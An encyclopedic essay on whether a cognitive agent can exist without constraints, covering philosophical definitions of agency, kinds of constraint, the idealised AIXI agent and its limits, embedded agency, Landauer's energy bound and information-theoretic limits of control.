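# Can a cognitive agent exist without constraints?

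## What "without constraints" could mean

A cognitive agent takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium swimming towards food, a person crossing a road, or a program that reads and answers messages. Every known agent works under limits. It has a finite supply of energy, needs surroundings of a certain kind, and may have to follow rules made by others. Whether an agent could exist without any such limits is a question for the philosophy of action and theoretical biology. It also concerns people who build artificial agents, since they chose many of their systems' limits themselves. The question can't be answered until "agent" and "constraint" are defined, because both words are used broadly.

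### Agents

In the broadest sense, agency is everywhere, because we can say that anything that affects something else acts on it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Agency*). The narrower sense that dominates recent philosophy goes back to G. E. M. Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who took intentional action as the basic case. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), whose first essay dates from 1963, gives the causal version. Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing urge) and believes that the action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason and argues that it causes the action.

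Davidson's example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it gives no reason for alerting the prowler. Davidson brings in causes because a person can have a reason for doing something, do it, and still have done it for some other reason. He thinks only a causal link can account for the "because" in "he did it because he wanted light".

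An agent of this sort needs beliefs and desires, which are hard to attribute to a bacterium. Davidson himself came to hold that only creatures with language have such attitudes. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) instead defines an agent as a system that distinguishes itself from its surroundings (individuality), is the active source of its exchanges with them (asymmetry), and regulates those exchanges by its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail (normativity). A gas in a container lacks individuality because only the container holds it together. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but she does not regulate them by any norm of her own. A kitten has a norm, a body temperature it must keep, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the active source of the exchange. A bacterium that swims up a gradient of food meets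 all three conditions.

Asymmetry gave them the most trouble. They considered defining the agent as whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird supplies very little and is surely doing something. Statistical measures of influence do no better, since a diver and someone falling off a cliff move in nearly the same way except for a split second. They settled on a weaker idea, modulation, and wrote it in three lines:

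dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E the state of its environment, and Q the set of conditions and constraints on how they interact. The top two lines treat agent and environment alike. The last line describes an influence in one direction, in which changes in the agent alter some of the conditions, p, for a limited time T. The diver uses her muscles to leave solid ground, and gravity then pulls her down. Acting therefore means changing some of the constraints on one's own interaction with the world, which suggests that constraints may be more than obstacles to action. The formalism has a weakness, as its inventors admit, because whether something counts as a condition p or as an ordinary variable is often the modeller's choice.

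The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the account as requiring metabolism, which would exclude existing machines from agency. The original account is less strict, because Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient but not necessary for agency and allow for other kinds of self-sustaining networks, such as habits. However, they do not count a system as an agent if it only satisfies norms set from outside, such as one that optimises a fixed function its designer picked.

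Whatever its merits for biology, this definition is a poor starting point for asking whether agents need constraints. It requires an agent to depend on conditions in its environment, which makes "every agent depends on its surroundings" true by definition. A wider definition allows a fairer test: an agent is any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in ways that tend to bring about some outcomes rather than others. This is close to the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. Barandiaran and colleagues object to definitions of this type because they use words like "sensing" and "action" without explaining them. That objection is fair, and the wider definition also counts thermostats as agents, but it doesn't assume that agents are dependent, precarious or obedient.

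The word "cognitive" adds little at this level. In the preprint *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024) describe a form of cognition that requires neither mental representations nor a living body. They write a change in a system as (Sx, e) → Sy, meaning that a system in state Sx meets the environmental condition e and passes into state Sy. Several conditions may produce the same change, in which case the system in effect treats them as equivalent. The same condition may also produce different changes, depending on the system's state. Cognition in this minimal sense is selective response, in which the system's own state helps determine what it does next. Even this cognition is limited, because the system's structure allows only a finite set of responses.

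Four cases cover most of the range: two organisms, a mathematical ideal that nobody could build as described, and a language model (a program trained to continue text) that runs in a loop and can issue commands to other software.

| Case | What it does | Do beliefs and desires cause its actions (Davidson)? | Is it an individual that acts by its own norms (Barandiaran and colleagues)? |
|---|---|---|---|
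| Bacterium | Detects chemicals and swims towards food | No, on Davidson's view that such attitudes require language | Yes |
| Human | Perceives, deliberates, acts | Yes | Yes, though not in a tremor |
| Idealised reasoner with unlimited computation | Takes in observations and picks the best action | Only if its probabilities and goals count as beliefs and desires | No, since it has no organisation to maintain |
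| Language-model agent in a data centre | Reads text and results from tools, then writes text and commands | Disputed: yes if talk of beliefs need only predict behaviour well, uncertain if it requires the right inner states | Doubtful, since designers and users set its goals and others maintain it |

### Five senses of constraint

A constraint is anything that excludes some of the states or actions that would otherwise be open to a system. Physicists often use the word more narrowly. Pattee (2001), in *The Physics of Symbols*, distinguishes the laws of nature, which are universal and inexorable, from constraints, which are local and cannot be derived from the laws. For example, it takes three thousand numbers to give the positions of a thousand freely moving particles. Locking the particles into a rigid body leaves the laws unchanged but restricts how the particles can move, so six numbers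 are enough, three for the body's position and three for its orientation.

On the wider definition, the laws of nature are constraints too, but they exclude things that are "otherwise open" only in the sense that one can imagine or describe them. A locked door, by contrast, excludes a room that one could enter if the door were unlocked. Philosophy Now's *The Laws of Nature* goes further and suggests that "constraining" laws may be a projection of our own experience, since we run into laws when we are trying to get something done, and they help as well as hinder. Friction slows a walker down, but she could not walk without it. This is a good reason not to think of laws as enforcing anything, though some things that one can describe still never happen.

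"Constraint" can mean several things. For each, it helps to ask who or what sets the constraint, whether the agent can break it, and whether anyone can remove it.

Nobody set the limits of physics and logic, and nobody can break or remove them. For example, no agent can send a signal faster than light or write a list that both contains and omits the same name.

A constitutive constraint is one that a system needs in order to be an agent. A bacterium's membrane, for example, keeps its chemistry together, and the bacterium makes the membrane itself. The membrane can be broken, but removing it permanently destroys the bacterium. The container around a gas also confines what is inside, but the gas did not build it, and removing it destroys no agent.

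Resource bounds are finite supplies of energy, time, memory, information or money. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026), a framework for designing machines that run with little human help, lists energy, memory and computation among the things an agent must secure to keep working. Circumstances set most of these bounds, and budgets set others. A person with ten pounds cannot spend twenty unless somebody lends her ten more. Any particular bound might be raised, even if no supply can be made infinite.

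Dependence means needing something outside oneself to continue to exist or act. It differs from a resource bound because it doesn't concern quantity. A car with an enormous tank still needs fuel. Sifakis mentions fuel, maintenance and sometimes the cooperation of other agents. An agent's make-up determines what it depends on. It makes little sense to speak of breaking a dependence, since an agent stops when it lacks what it needs. Redesign can remove a dependence but often replaces it with another, as when a manufacturer swaps a petrol engine for a battery.

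Imposed restrictions are limits that another party places on an agent and could lift. For example, a trading program may be allowed to close deals only up to a certain sum, which whoever granted that authority can raise. Human supervision of AI systems seems to be a constraint of this kind, although some people argue that it is more than that.

The same thing can fall under several of these headings. A data centre's electricity supply is finite, so it is a resource bound. A language model running there cannot work without it, so it is also a dependence. If the operator threatens to cut the power unless the model keeps to certain tasks, the supply becomes a means of imposing a restriction.

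### Why a driver can ignore a red light but not a wall

Sifakis distinguishes physical constraints from norms with two examples from the road. Concrete barriers stop a car. A red light signals drivers to stop but does not block the way, and a driver who runs it may be fined but may also arrive sooner. Sifakis treats this as an ordinary trade-off in which the agent weighs the gain against the sanction. A norm therefore forbids an action without making it physically impossible, and often attaches a penalty to it.

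A law of nature describes what happens. If a planet left the path that a supposed law predicts, astronomers would look for an unseen body or correct the law rather than conclude that the planet had violated it. As Barandiaran and colleagues write, planets cannot "fail" to follow the laws of nature. A traffic rule states what drivers ought to do, so a driver can violate it, and the rule remains in force when that happens.

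Sifakis's barrier example needs a further distinction between constraints an agent cannot break and constraints nobody can remove. The car cannot drive through the concrete, and nobody can change the physics that stops it, but people put the barrier there and a road crew with a crane can take it away. People who want to restrict an agent can often choose between a rule and a physical limit. For example, they can post a speed limit or fit the engine with a device that holds the car below that speed. The device is much harder for the driver to defy, but a mechanic can still remove it. Software permissions can also take either form. An instruction not to open a file is like the speed limit sign, while withholding the password is more like the device, at least until the agent finds a way around it.

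### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose it is true that no agent is free of constraints. That could mean, or seem to support, any of the following:

1. Every agent is under some constraint.
2. Some one constraint binds every agent.
3. This particular constraint on this agent cannot be removed.

In logical notation, with B(c, a) for "constraint c binds agent a", the top two claims are ∀a ∃c B(c, a) and ∃c ∀a B(c, a). They differ only in the order of "every" and "some", but the first can be true when the second is false. For example, every person lives in some country, but no single country holds everyone. A person can also change countries, as Maria would if she moved from Portugal to Brazil.

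Strengthening the premise does not help. Suppose countries covered the whole Earth, so that a person *had* to live in one. Maria could still leave Portugal, as long as she moved to another country. A constraint can also be universal without being permanent. If everyone alive happened to live in a single country, they might all be free to found a second one next year.

The claims need different evidence. To show that a single constraint binds every agent, someone has to name it. The laws of physics are an obvious candidate for agents in the physical world, but they apply equally to stones, so they reveal little about agency. To show that a particular constraint on a particular agent cannot be removed, someone has to examine that agent, what holds the constraint in place, and who might be able to undo it. General truths about agents will rarely settle this. Someone who argues that AI systems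 will always remain under human control because no agent escapes constraints has replaced one claim with another. They may also have changed the meaning of "constraint", since physics can make the premise true, while the conclusion is about permissions that people grant and withdraw.

A single unconstrained agent would refute both the claim that every agent is under some constraint and the stronger claim that one particular constraint applies to all agents. No organism or machine looks like a promising candidate. The most likely candidate is a theoretical agent, because a theorist can give it as much computing power as she likes.

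## An ideal agent with unlimited computation

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power and memory. It starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, and Hutter designed it to do well in any environment that a computer program could simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure by definition. If an unconstrained agent is conceivable, it should look something like AIXI.

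### The formula

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a_k and then receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k, which is a number. An AIXI that plays chess might see the board after every move and receive a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Its life ends after cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action in one line. If e_k stands for the observation and reward of cycle k taken together, the rule is:

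a_k := arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Each program q stands for a possible world, which takes in the agent's actions and outputs what the agent perceives. The last sum covers only the programs that agree with everything the agent has perceived so far and then continue with one particular future. Each has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future. Each Σ to their left averages over what the world might do next, and each max selects the agent's best reply. The "arg max" at the start picks the first action of the best plan.

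Suppose that only two programs still agree with AIXI's experience, one 10 bits long and one 13 bits long. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, a ratio of eight to one, so AIXI gives the shorter program a probability of 8/9. One cycle is left and there are two levers. In the 10-bit world the left lever pays 1 and the right lever nothing. In the 13-bit world the right lever pays 5 and the left lever nothing. The left lever is worth 8/9 on average and the right lever 5/9, so AIXI pulls the left one. If the right lever paid 10 in the 13-bit world, it would be worth 10/9 and AIXI would pull it, even though it thinks the 10-bit world much more likely. (In reality infinitely many programs would always be left.)

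Unlimited computation makes some hard problems trivial. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, which is secure because it is difficult to split a very large number into its two prime factors. AIXI could read the message if it had the public key, because the key determines the factors and finding them takes only calculation. If AIXI can't calculate something, it has to learn it from experience, by discarding programs that turn out to be wrong.

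### Why nobody can run it

To compute the last sum, AIXI would have to know which of infinitely many programs ever produce the right output. Some programs run forever and produce nothing, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. AIXI's sum can be approximated by running all the programs in parallel and adding each program's weight when its output matches. The total rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how large the remaining error is.

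Hutter therefore calls AIXI "limit-computable", which means that successive approximations eventually settle on the right action, although no one ever knows that they have. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI may be even harder to compute than this unless one accepts an action within a small margin of the best. If two actions have exactly equal value, for example, the estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other. A faster computer would not help, because the obstacle is logical.

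Hutter's 2003 paper also describes AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl first searches all mathematical proofs up to some length and keeps the programs that are proven never to overstate the reward they can expect. In every cycle it runs all of these programs, each of which proposes an action and estimates the reward, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. The proofs prevent a program from getting its action chosen by overstating the reward.

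Hutter proves that AIXItl can justify estimates at least as high as those of any program within these limits that has a short enough proof. The guarantee does not cover programs that act well but are very hard to prove good. Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, after a far longer initial search for proofs. A length limit of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, already allows about 10^30 programs. If each needed just one step, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years per cycle.

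Practical approximations of the ideal agent give up most of its generality. Hutter reports that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. It combines a data compression method with a search through some of the possible futures.

### What the formula leaves in place

Unlimited computing power would free AIXI from limits on computation, but its definition still contains several other constraints.

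| What the theorist fixes | What this excludes | What the theorist could choose instead |
|---|---|---|
| A finite set of actions | Any move outside the set | Another set, or a larger one |
| One input channel | Anything that does not arrive as an observation or a reward | Richer observations |
| A reward signal | Any goal except a high total reward | A different signal |
| A horizon, m | Any concern for what happens after cycle m | A later end, or rewards that count for less the later they come |
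| A universal machine, U | Other standards of what counts as a short program | Another machine |
| Computable worlds | Worlds that no program can simulate | A wider class, with more powerful imaginary machines |

Hutter allows any finite set of actions, any reasonable universal machine and any large finite lifetime. AIXI needs some set of actions but no particular one, just as a person has to live in some country but no particular one. With no actions at all it would not be an agent, and with no input it would have nothing to respond to, so the need for actions and input is a constitutive constraint. Without a reward or some other standard of success, the formula would not rank any action above another.

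Removing the horizon can prevent an agent from ever collecting a reward. If the reward grows by one point for every cycle the agent waits, an agent that lives forever always does better by waiting one more cycle. Hutter regards the choice of horizon as the only significant arbitrary element in AIXI.

AIXI also lacks information, and calculation cannot make up for that. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where it receives a reward of 1 in every later cycle, or to "hell", where it receives 0. There are two possible worlds, and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other, so any first action is catastrophic in one of them. Similarly, if a lock has 10,000 possible codes and there is no clue to the right one, any agent will in the worst case try 9,999 wrong codes first, however long it thinks beforehand.

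### Why a learner needs a bias

The choice of universal machine determines which programs are short, and therefore which theories AIXI prefers before it has seen anything. A small example shows why an agent cannot do without such preferences and rely on experience alone to choose between theories.

Three switches control a lamp by some unknown rule. Each switch can be up or down, which makes 8 settings, and since the lamp may be on or off in each of them there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. A learner tries 6 of the 8 settings and finds that the lamp is on exactly when switch A is up. It has not yet tried "all three up" or "only B and C up". Four rules agree with everything it has seen:

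| Rule | All three up | Only B and C up |
|---|---|---|
| On if A is up | On | Off |
| On if A is up, or if B and C are both up | On | On |
| On if A is up, unless B and C are both up | Off | Off |
| On if A is up or B and C are both up, but not in both cases | Off | On |

For each untried setting, two of the remaining rules predict "on" and two predict "off". If the learner tries one of the two settings, two rules remain, and they disagree about the other setting. Computing power makes no difference, because anyone can write out all 256 rules on a sheet of paper. To predict better than by guessing, the learner has to favour some rules for a reason other than that they agree with the data.

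The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that no learner can generalise without a bias, meaning a preference among the rules that fit its data. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s gave the idea a general mathematical form. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a simple version. If all possible rules are equally likely, every learning method has the same expected error on cases it has not seen, which is one half when there are two possible answers.

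A bias is a constitutive constraint only on agents that learn from experience. Agents that don't learn depend on a fixed rule instead. A thermostat, for example, doesn't compare hypotheses, so it doesn't need a bias toward any of them, but its built-in rule determines every response in advance.

One objection is that AIXI's bias is very mild, because a preference for short programs rules out no computable world. The theorem's assumption that all rules are equally likely is also odd. Nearly all long sequences are so irregular that no program much shorter than the sequence can produce them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that such data are extremely rare in practice and that a preference for simplicity is enough to learn from simple data.

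That is a good reason to adopt this bias, but it is still a bias. The world might not be simple, and a learner who expected no regularity could not treat past regularity as evidence of more to come. Which rule is simplest also depends on the programming language. One language might have a single symbol for "on if A is up, unless B and C are both up" and need a long expression for "on if A is up". A learner who used that language would expect the lamp to be off when all three switches are up.

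### Priors that an agent never unlearns

For a system that only predicts, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that changing the universal machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. They then show that AIXI has no such guarantee, because its actions affect which data it sees.

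Leike and Hutter's main construction is the "dogmatic prior". A prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to possible worlds before it has any experience. For any rule of behaviour that a program could follow, such as "always pull the left lever", there is a possible world that behaves just as AIXI would otherwise expect while the agent follows the rule, but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it breaks the rule. Leike and Hutter show that a universal machine exists on which this world gets nearly all the weight, and all the other computable worlds share the small remainder.

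Suppose rewards are scaled so that an agent's expected reward always lies between 0 and 1, and a small threshold ε is set at, say, 0.01. The punishing world then has a weight of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. If AIXI breaks the rule, it can get a reward only in the other worlds, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. As long as its expected reward for following the rule is more than 0.01, AIXI follows it. AIXI never learns of its mistake from experience, because the punishing world and the ordinary ones predict exactly the same observations for an agent that obeys. It could tell them apart only by breaking the rule, which it has no reason to risk.

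As a result, AIXI can do worse than random guessing. In a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a rule that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 per bit on average. AIXI could stick to that rule for ever, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. Leike and Hutter also construct a prior for agents with a finite lifetime that makes every possible behaviour equally good. It follows that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only on a measure that uses the same universal machine as AIXI does, and it may score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

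Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, which is a reason not to choose one, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for a natural machine. One proposed test requires that a machine can imitate an ordinary one with only a short extra program. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to do this, so the test would hardly exclude it.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. Tor Lattimore designed such an agent in 2013, and its average performance approaches the optimum whichever universal machine it starts from. However, it sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and it may walk into a trap that it can't leave. The dogma is therefore a constraint that a designer can easily remove by choosing another prior, but the agent's own calculations favour keeping it.

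### An agent outside its own world

Whichever machine is chosen, AIXI and its environment exchange actions and observations, but the environment cannot interfere with the calculation by which AIXI chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. They call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate.

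A real agent runs on a body or a computer that is part of the world it acts in, so it can fail. Hutter pointed out in 2003 that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then suddenly stop, which gives it no chance to learn from its first failure. He concluded that a robot needs some built-in abilities to keep it going while it learns, much as animals rely on reflexes and often on parents.

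AIXI can represent its own destruction only as an end to its observations, so critics are nearly right when they say, as they often do, that it cannot represent it at all. The probabilities that AIXI gives to possible future observations may add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter mention that the missing part can be read as a chance of death, although they regard it mainly as a technical device. AIXI can thus consider a world in which its observations stop after a hammer falls, but not one in which the hammer damages its computer and makes it choose badly from then on. This is because each max in the formula is calculated on the assumption that AIXI will still choose the best action in later cycles.

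AIXI also cannot consider a world that contains AIXI, because every world on its list is computable and AIXI is not. Making the agent computable does not by itself remove the problem. An agent that examines every world a program can simulate in t steps per cycle needs far more than t steps to do so. A world containing this agent therefore takes too long to simulate and is not on the agent's list.

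These are the problems of an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about and made of the same stuff. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed several degrees of embedding in 2012. In the most extreme, the agent is just bits on the memory tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this version seems to capture every problem of embedding, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

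### Putting the agent back into its world

A simpler idea is to let the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as external inputs and predicts only its observations. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, that treats actions and observations as one long sequence and favors short programs that generate the whole sequence.

In one test world, the agent picks 0 or 1 and then perceives the number it picked. Ordinary AIXI learns this echo, but after some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably sure of it. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 at every step, joint AIXI learns the echo and any other world without chance. Both proofs allow an adversary to choose the actions. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that prevent it from learning by itself.

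Joint AIXI is still harder to compute than any world it considers. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute addressed this problem in 2015 with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle. Such a program could query the oracle about whether its own output will be 0 or 1, then output the opposite, making any definite answer false. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering such questions at random, with equal probability for each answer. An AIXI equipped with the oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself.

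The oracle is closer to actual computers than it sounds, because successive approximations can converge on such an oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) restates an earlier proof of this and extends it beyond programs whose output consists of zeros and ones. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach but point out that the resulting agent still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would evaluate a chance to improve itself.

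*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles in the most developed theory of an embedded AIXI so far. It takes the idea of embedded agency from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019). Each agent holds beliefs about whole universes that include itself, and has to find out what it will do as well as what will happen to it.

This changes how the agent decides. Suppose that two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both refuse, each gets 1. If only one refuses, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that regards its choice as independent of the other's will refuse, because refusing earns more points whatever the other does, so both get 1. An agent of the new kind takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. It expects 3 from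 cooperating and 1 from refusing, so it cooperates. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such evidence should count, since the agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice. The theory also guarantees good predictions only if the true universe is among those that the agent considers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their ideal agents meet this condition, but the proof requires the oracles.

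*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) likewise treats agent and environment as one process that receives no input from outside, so a model of this process predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. Two histories count as the same state of this process if they lead to the same probabilities for all later actions and observations.

All of these models include the agent's choices in the world but leave out the computation needed to make them. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, lists among the problems of embedded AI how a system should value an increase in its own limited computing resources. This problem doesn't arise for AIXI, which has unlimited computation. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) builds such limits into its equations. Its agent has a limited capacity to observe, to update its memory and its model of the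 world, and to act. The agent may be able to change these capacities, and its movements and upkeep also use resources.

In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), an agent's work includes reading an observation, deciding what to compute and storing the result. An agent that has to do this work benefits from keeping the answer to a long calculation, because it can reuse it. AIXI would lose nothing by repeating the calculation every time.

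## Physical limits and bounded rationality

The definition of AIXI assumes unlimited computation, but an agent with a body or a computer needs physical resources for what it does. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing information and limits how well an agent can control something it knows little about. No agent can escape these limits, but brains and chips use so much more energy than the minimum that other constraints usually limit them first.

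### The energy price of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of memory releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. In a warm room (300 K), the bound is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

A single gas molecule in a box shows where the formula comes from. Let a molecule in the left half stand for 0 and a molecule in the right half for 1. To erase the bit, someone has to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started, for example by sliding a piston slowly from the right-hand wall to the middle. In a space of volume V the molecule pushes back with an average pressure of kT/V, so the work over the whole stroke is

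W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

with the integral running from half the box to the full box. The molecule ends up no hotter than before, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. A faster piston has to do more work, and as *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) points out, every erasure that finishes in a finite time costs more than the bound. Physicists have checked the principle in the laboratory. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014), for instance, describes a test on tiny magnets, which magnetic fields along two axes reset.

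Since the bound is proportional to temperature, a colder memory takes less energy to erase. Cooling a memory in a warm room saves no energy overall, because even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy as the colder memory saves. A low temperature could save energy for a machine in surroundings that are already cold, such as deep space.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second under the bound. Real brains and chips are far less efficient. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) estimates that acquiring one bit at a synapse, a junction between nerve cells, takes about 5 million kT. A nerve impulse uses 23 picojoules according to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), and *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives about 10^−17 joules for one switching event in a modern computer.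 Nvidia rates its B200, an AI chip that first shipped in 2024, at roughly 2.2 × 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second on about 1,000 watts.

| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's bound for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching event in a computer | 1 × 10^−17 | 3,500 |
| Acquiring one bit at a synapse | 2 × 10^−14 | 7 million |
| Sixteen-bit operation on a B200 at peak speed | 4.5 × 10^−13 | 150 million |
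| Nerve impulse | 2.3 × 10^−11 | 8 billion |

These events involve very different amounts of computation. A nerve impulse can reach thousands of synapses, and an operation on sixteen-bit numbers discards more than one bit. *Scenarios and branch points* estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers discards between N and N log N bits, or 16 to 64 bits here. On that estimate, the chip uses a few million times the minimum energy, about the same multiple as the synapse.

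Comparing whole systems requires a guess about how much the brain computes. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* assumes 10^16 calculations a second on 10 watts. At that rate, the chip uses about 450 times as much energy per operation as the brain uses per calculation. If the brain's true rate were 10^14, which is also within the range of published estimates, the chip would use only about four times as much.

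### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only to computations that erase information. A computer that swaps two bits can recover the old state by swapping them again, so the swap erases nothing and the bound sets no minimum on the energy it dissipates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A computer that keeps only the output cannot recover which pair it was.

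Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can avoid such losses. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear its memory. So in principle, thinking requires no minimum amount of energy, and the 7 × 10^21 erasures a second do not limit what an agent could compute on 20 watts.

Reversible computers are hard to build. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) notes that many designs lack a physical process that can compute reversibly with any efficiency. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) lists published designs for reversible adders, multipliers and processors, but ordinary computers still discard bits at nearly every step. A reversible machine also needs extra memory or steps, and it has to run slowly to waste little heat.

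An agent has the further problem, which a calculator does not, that it keeps receiving observations it can't fully predict. Running a program backwards clears the intermediate results because the machine can derive them again from its inputs, but it can't derive an unpredictable observation from anything. A camera that records one unpredictable bit a second records about 32 million bits in a year. If its memory is finite, it must eventually overwrite some of them and release at least as much heat as Landauer's principle requires. For an agent with the best possible hardware, the minimum energy use would therefore depend on how much it observes and forgets rather than on how much it computes.

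### Why control needs information

Suppose a gust of wind can leave a camera pointing in any of eight compass directions, and its motor can turn it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The operator wants it to point north. If the gust leaves it facing north, east, south or west, one of the four turns will bring it to north. If it faces a diagonal direction such as north-east, none will. The operator can at best bring all four diagonals to a single direction, say north-east. With eight disturbances and four responses, at least two outcomes remain.

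The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned this kind of counting into a general law, which *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) calls the law of requisite variety. "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. As *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) restates the law, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances divided by the variety of the regulator's responses. With 8 disturbances and 4 responses, the minimum is 8/4 = 2 outcomes. In bits, the division becomes a subtraction, so the minimum is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

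The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. If the regulator makes the same response to two different disturbances, two different outcomes follow. Each response can therefore produce the target outcome for at most one disturbance, so four responses can produce it for at most four.

Passive protection, or buffering, reduces the number of responses an agent needs. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a term K for it. If a heavier base stopped gusts from leaving the camera pointing diagonally, K would be one bit and the four turns would be enough.

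*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) observes that the law depends heavily on its way of counting disturbances, which assumes that one response to two disturbances gives two outcomes. A motor that drives the camera round until it hits a stop at north deals with all eight directions with a single response. However, it also turns eight possible states into one, which erases three bits, so by Landauer's bound it must release at least 3kT ln 2 of heat. An agent can sometimes reset a system instead of knowing its state, but resetting it takes energy.

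Having enough responses also doesn't guarantee control. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) points out that an agent may have a different response for every condition and still choose the wrong ones. To choose well, the operator has to know which way the camera is facing.

How much knowledge is worth is the subject of Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They measure disorder by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 3 bits for eight equally likely directions. Their theorem is

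ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

ΔH_open is the most entropy a controller can remove without measuring the system. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is the number of bits the controller has learned about the system. ΔH_closed is the entropy it can remove when it acts on that information. Each bit of information lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

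In their simplest example, a system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can either leave the state alone or flip it. If the controller doesn't measure the state, both choices leave the state as uncertain as before. If it measures the state perfectly, it gains one bit, flips the state whenever it is 1, and removes all the uncertainty. If its sensor is right only 90% of the time, the reading supplies 0.53 bits. After the controller acts on that reading, the state is 0 with probability 0.9, which leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, the same amount the reading supplied. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* proves that the bound can be reached in this way.

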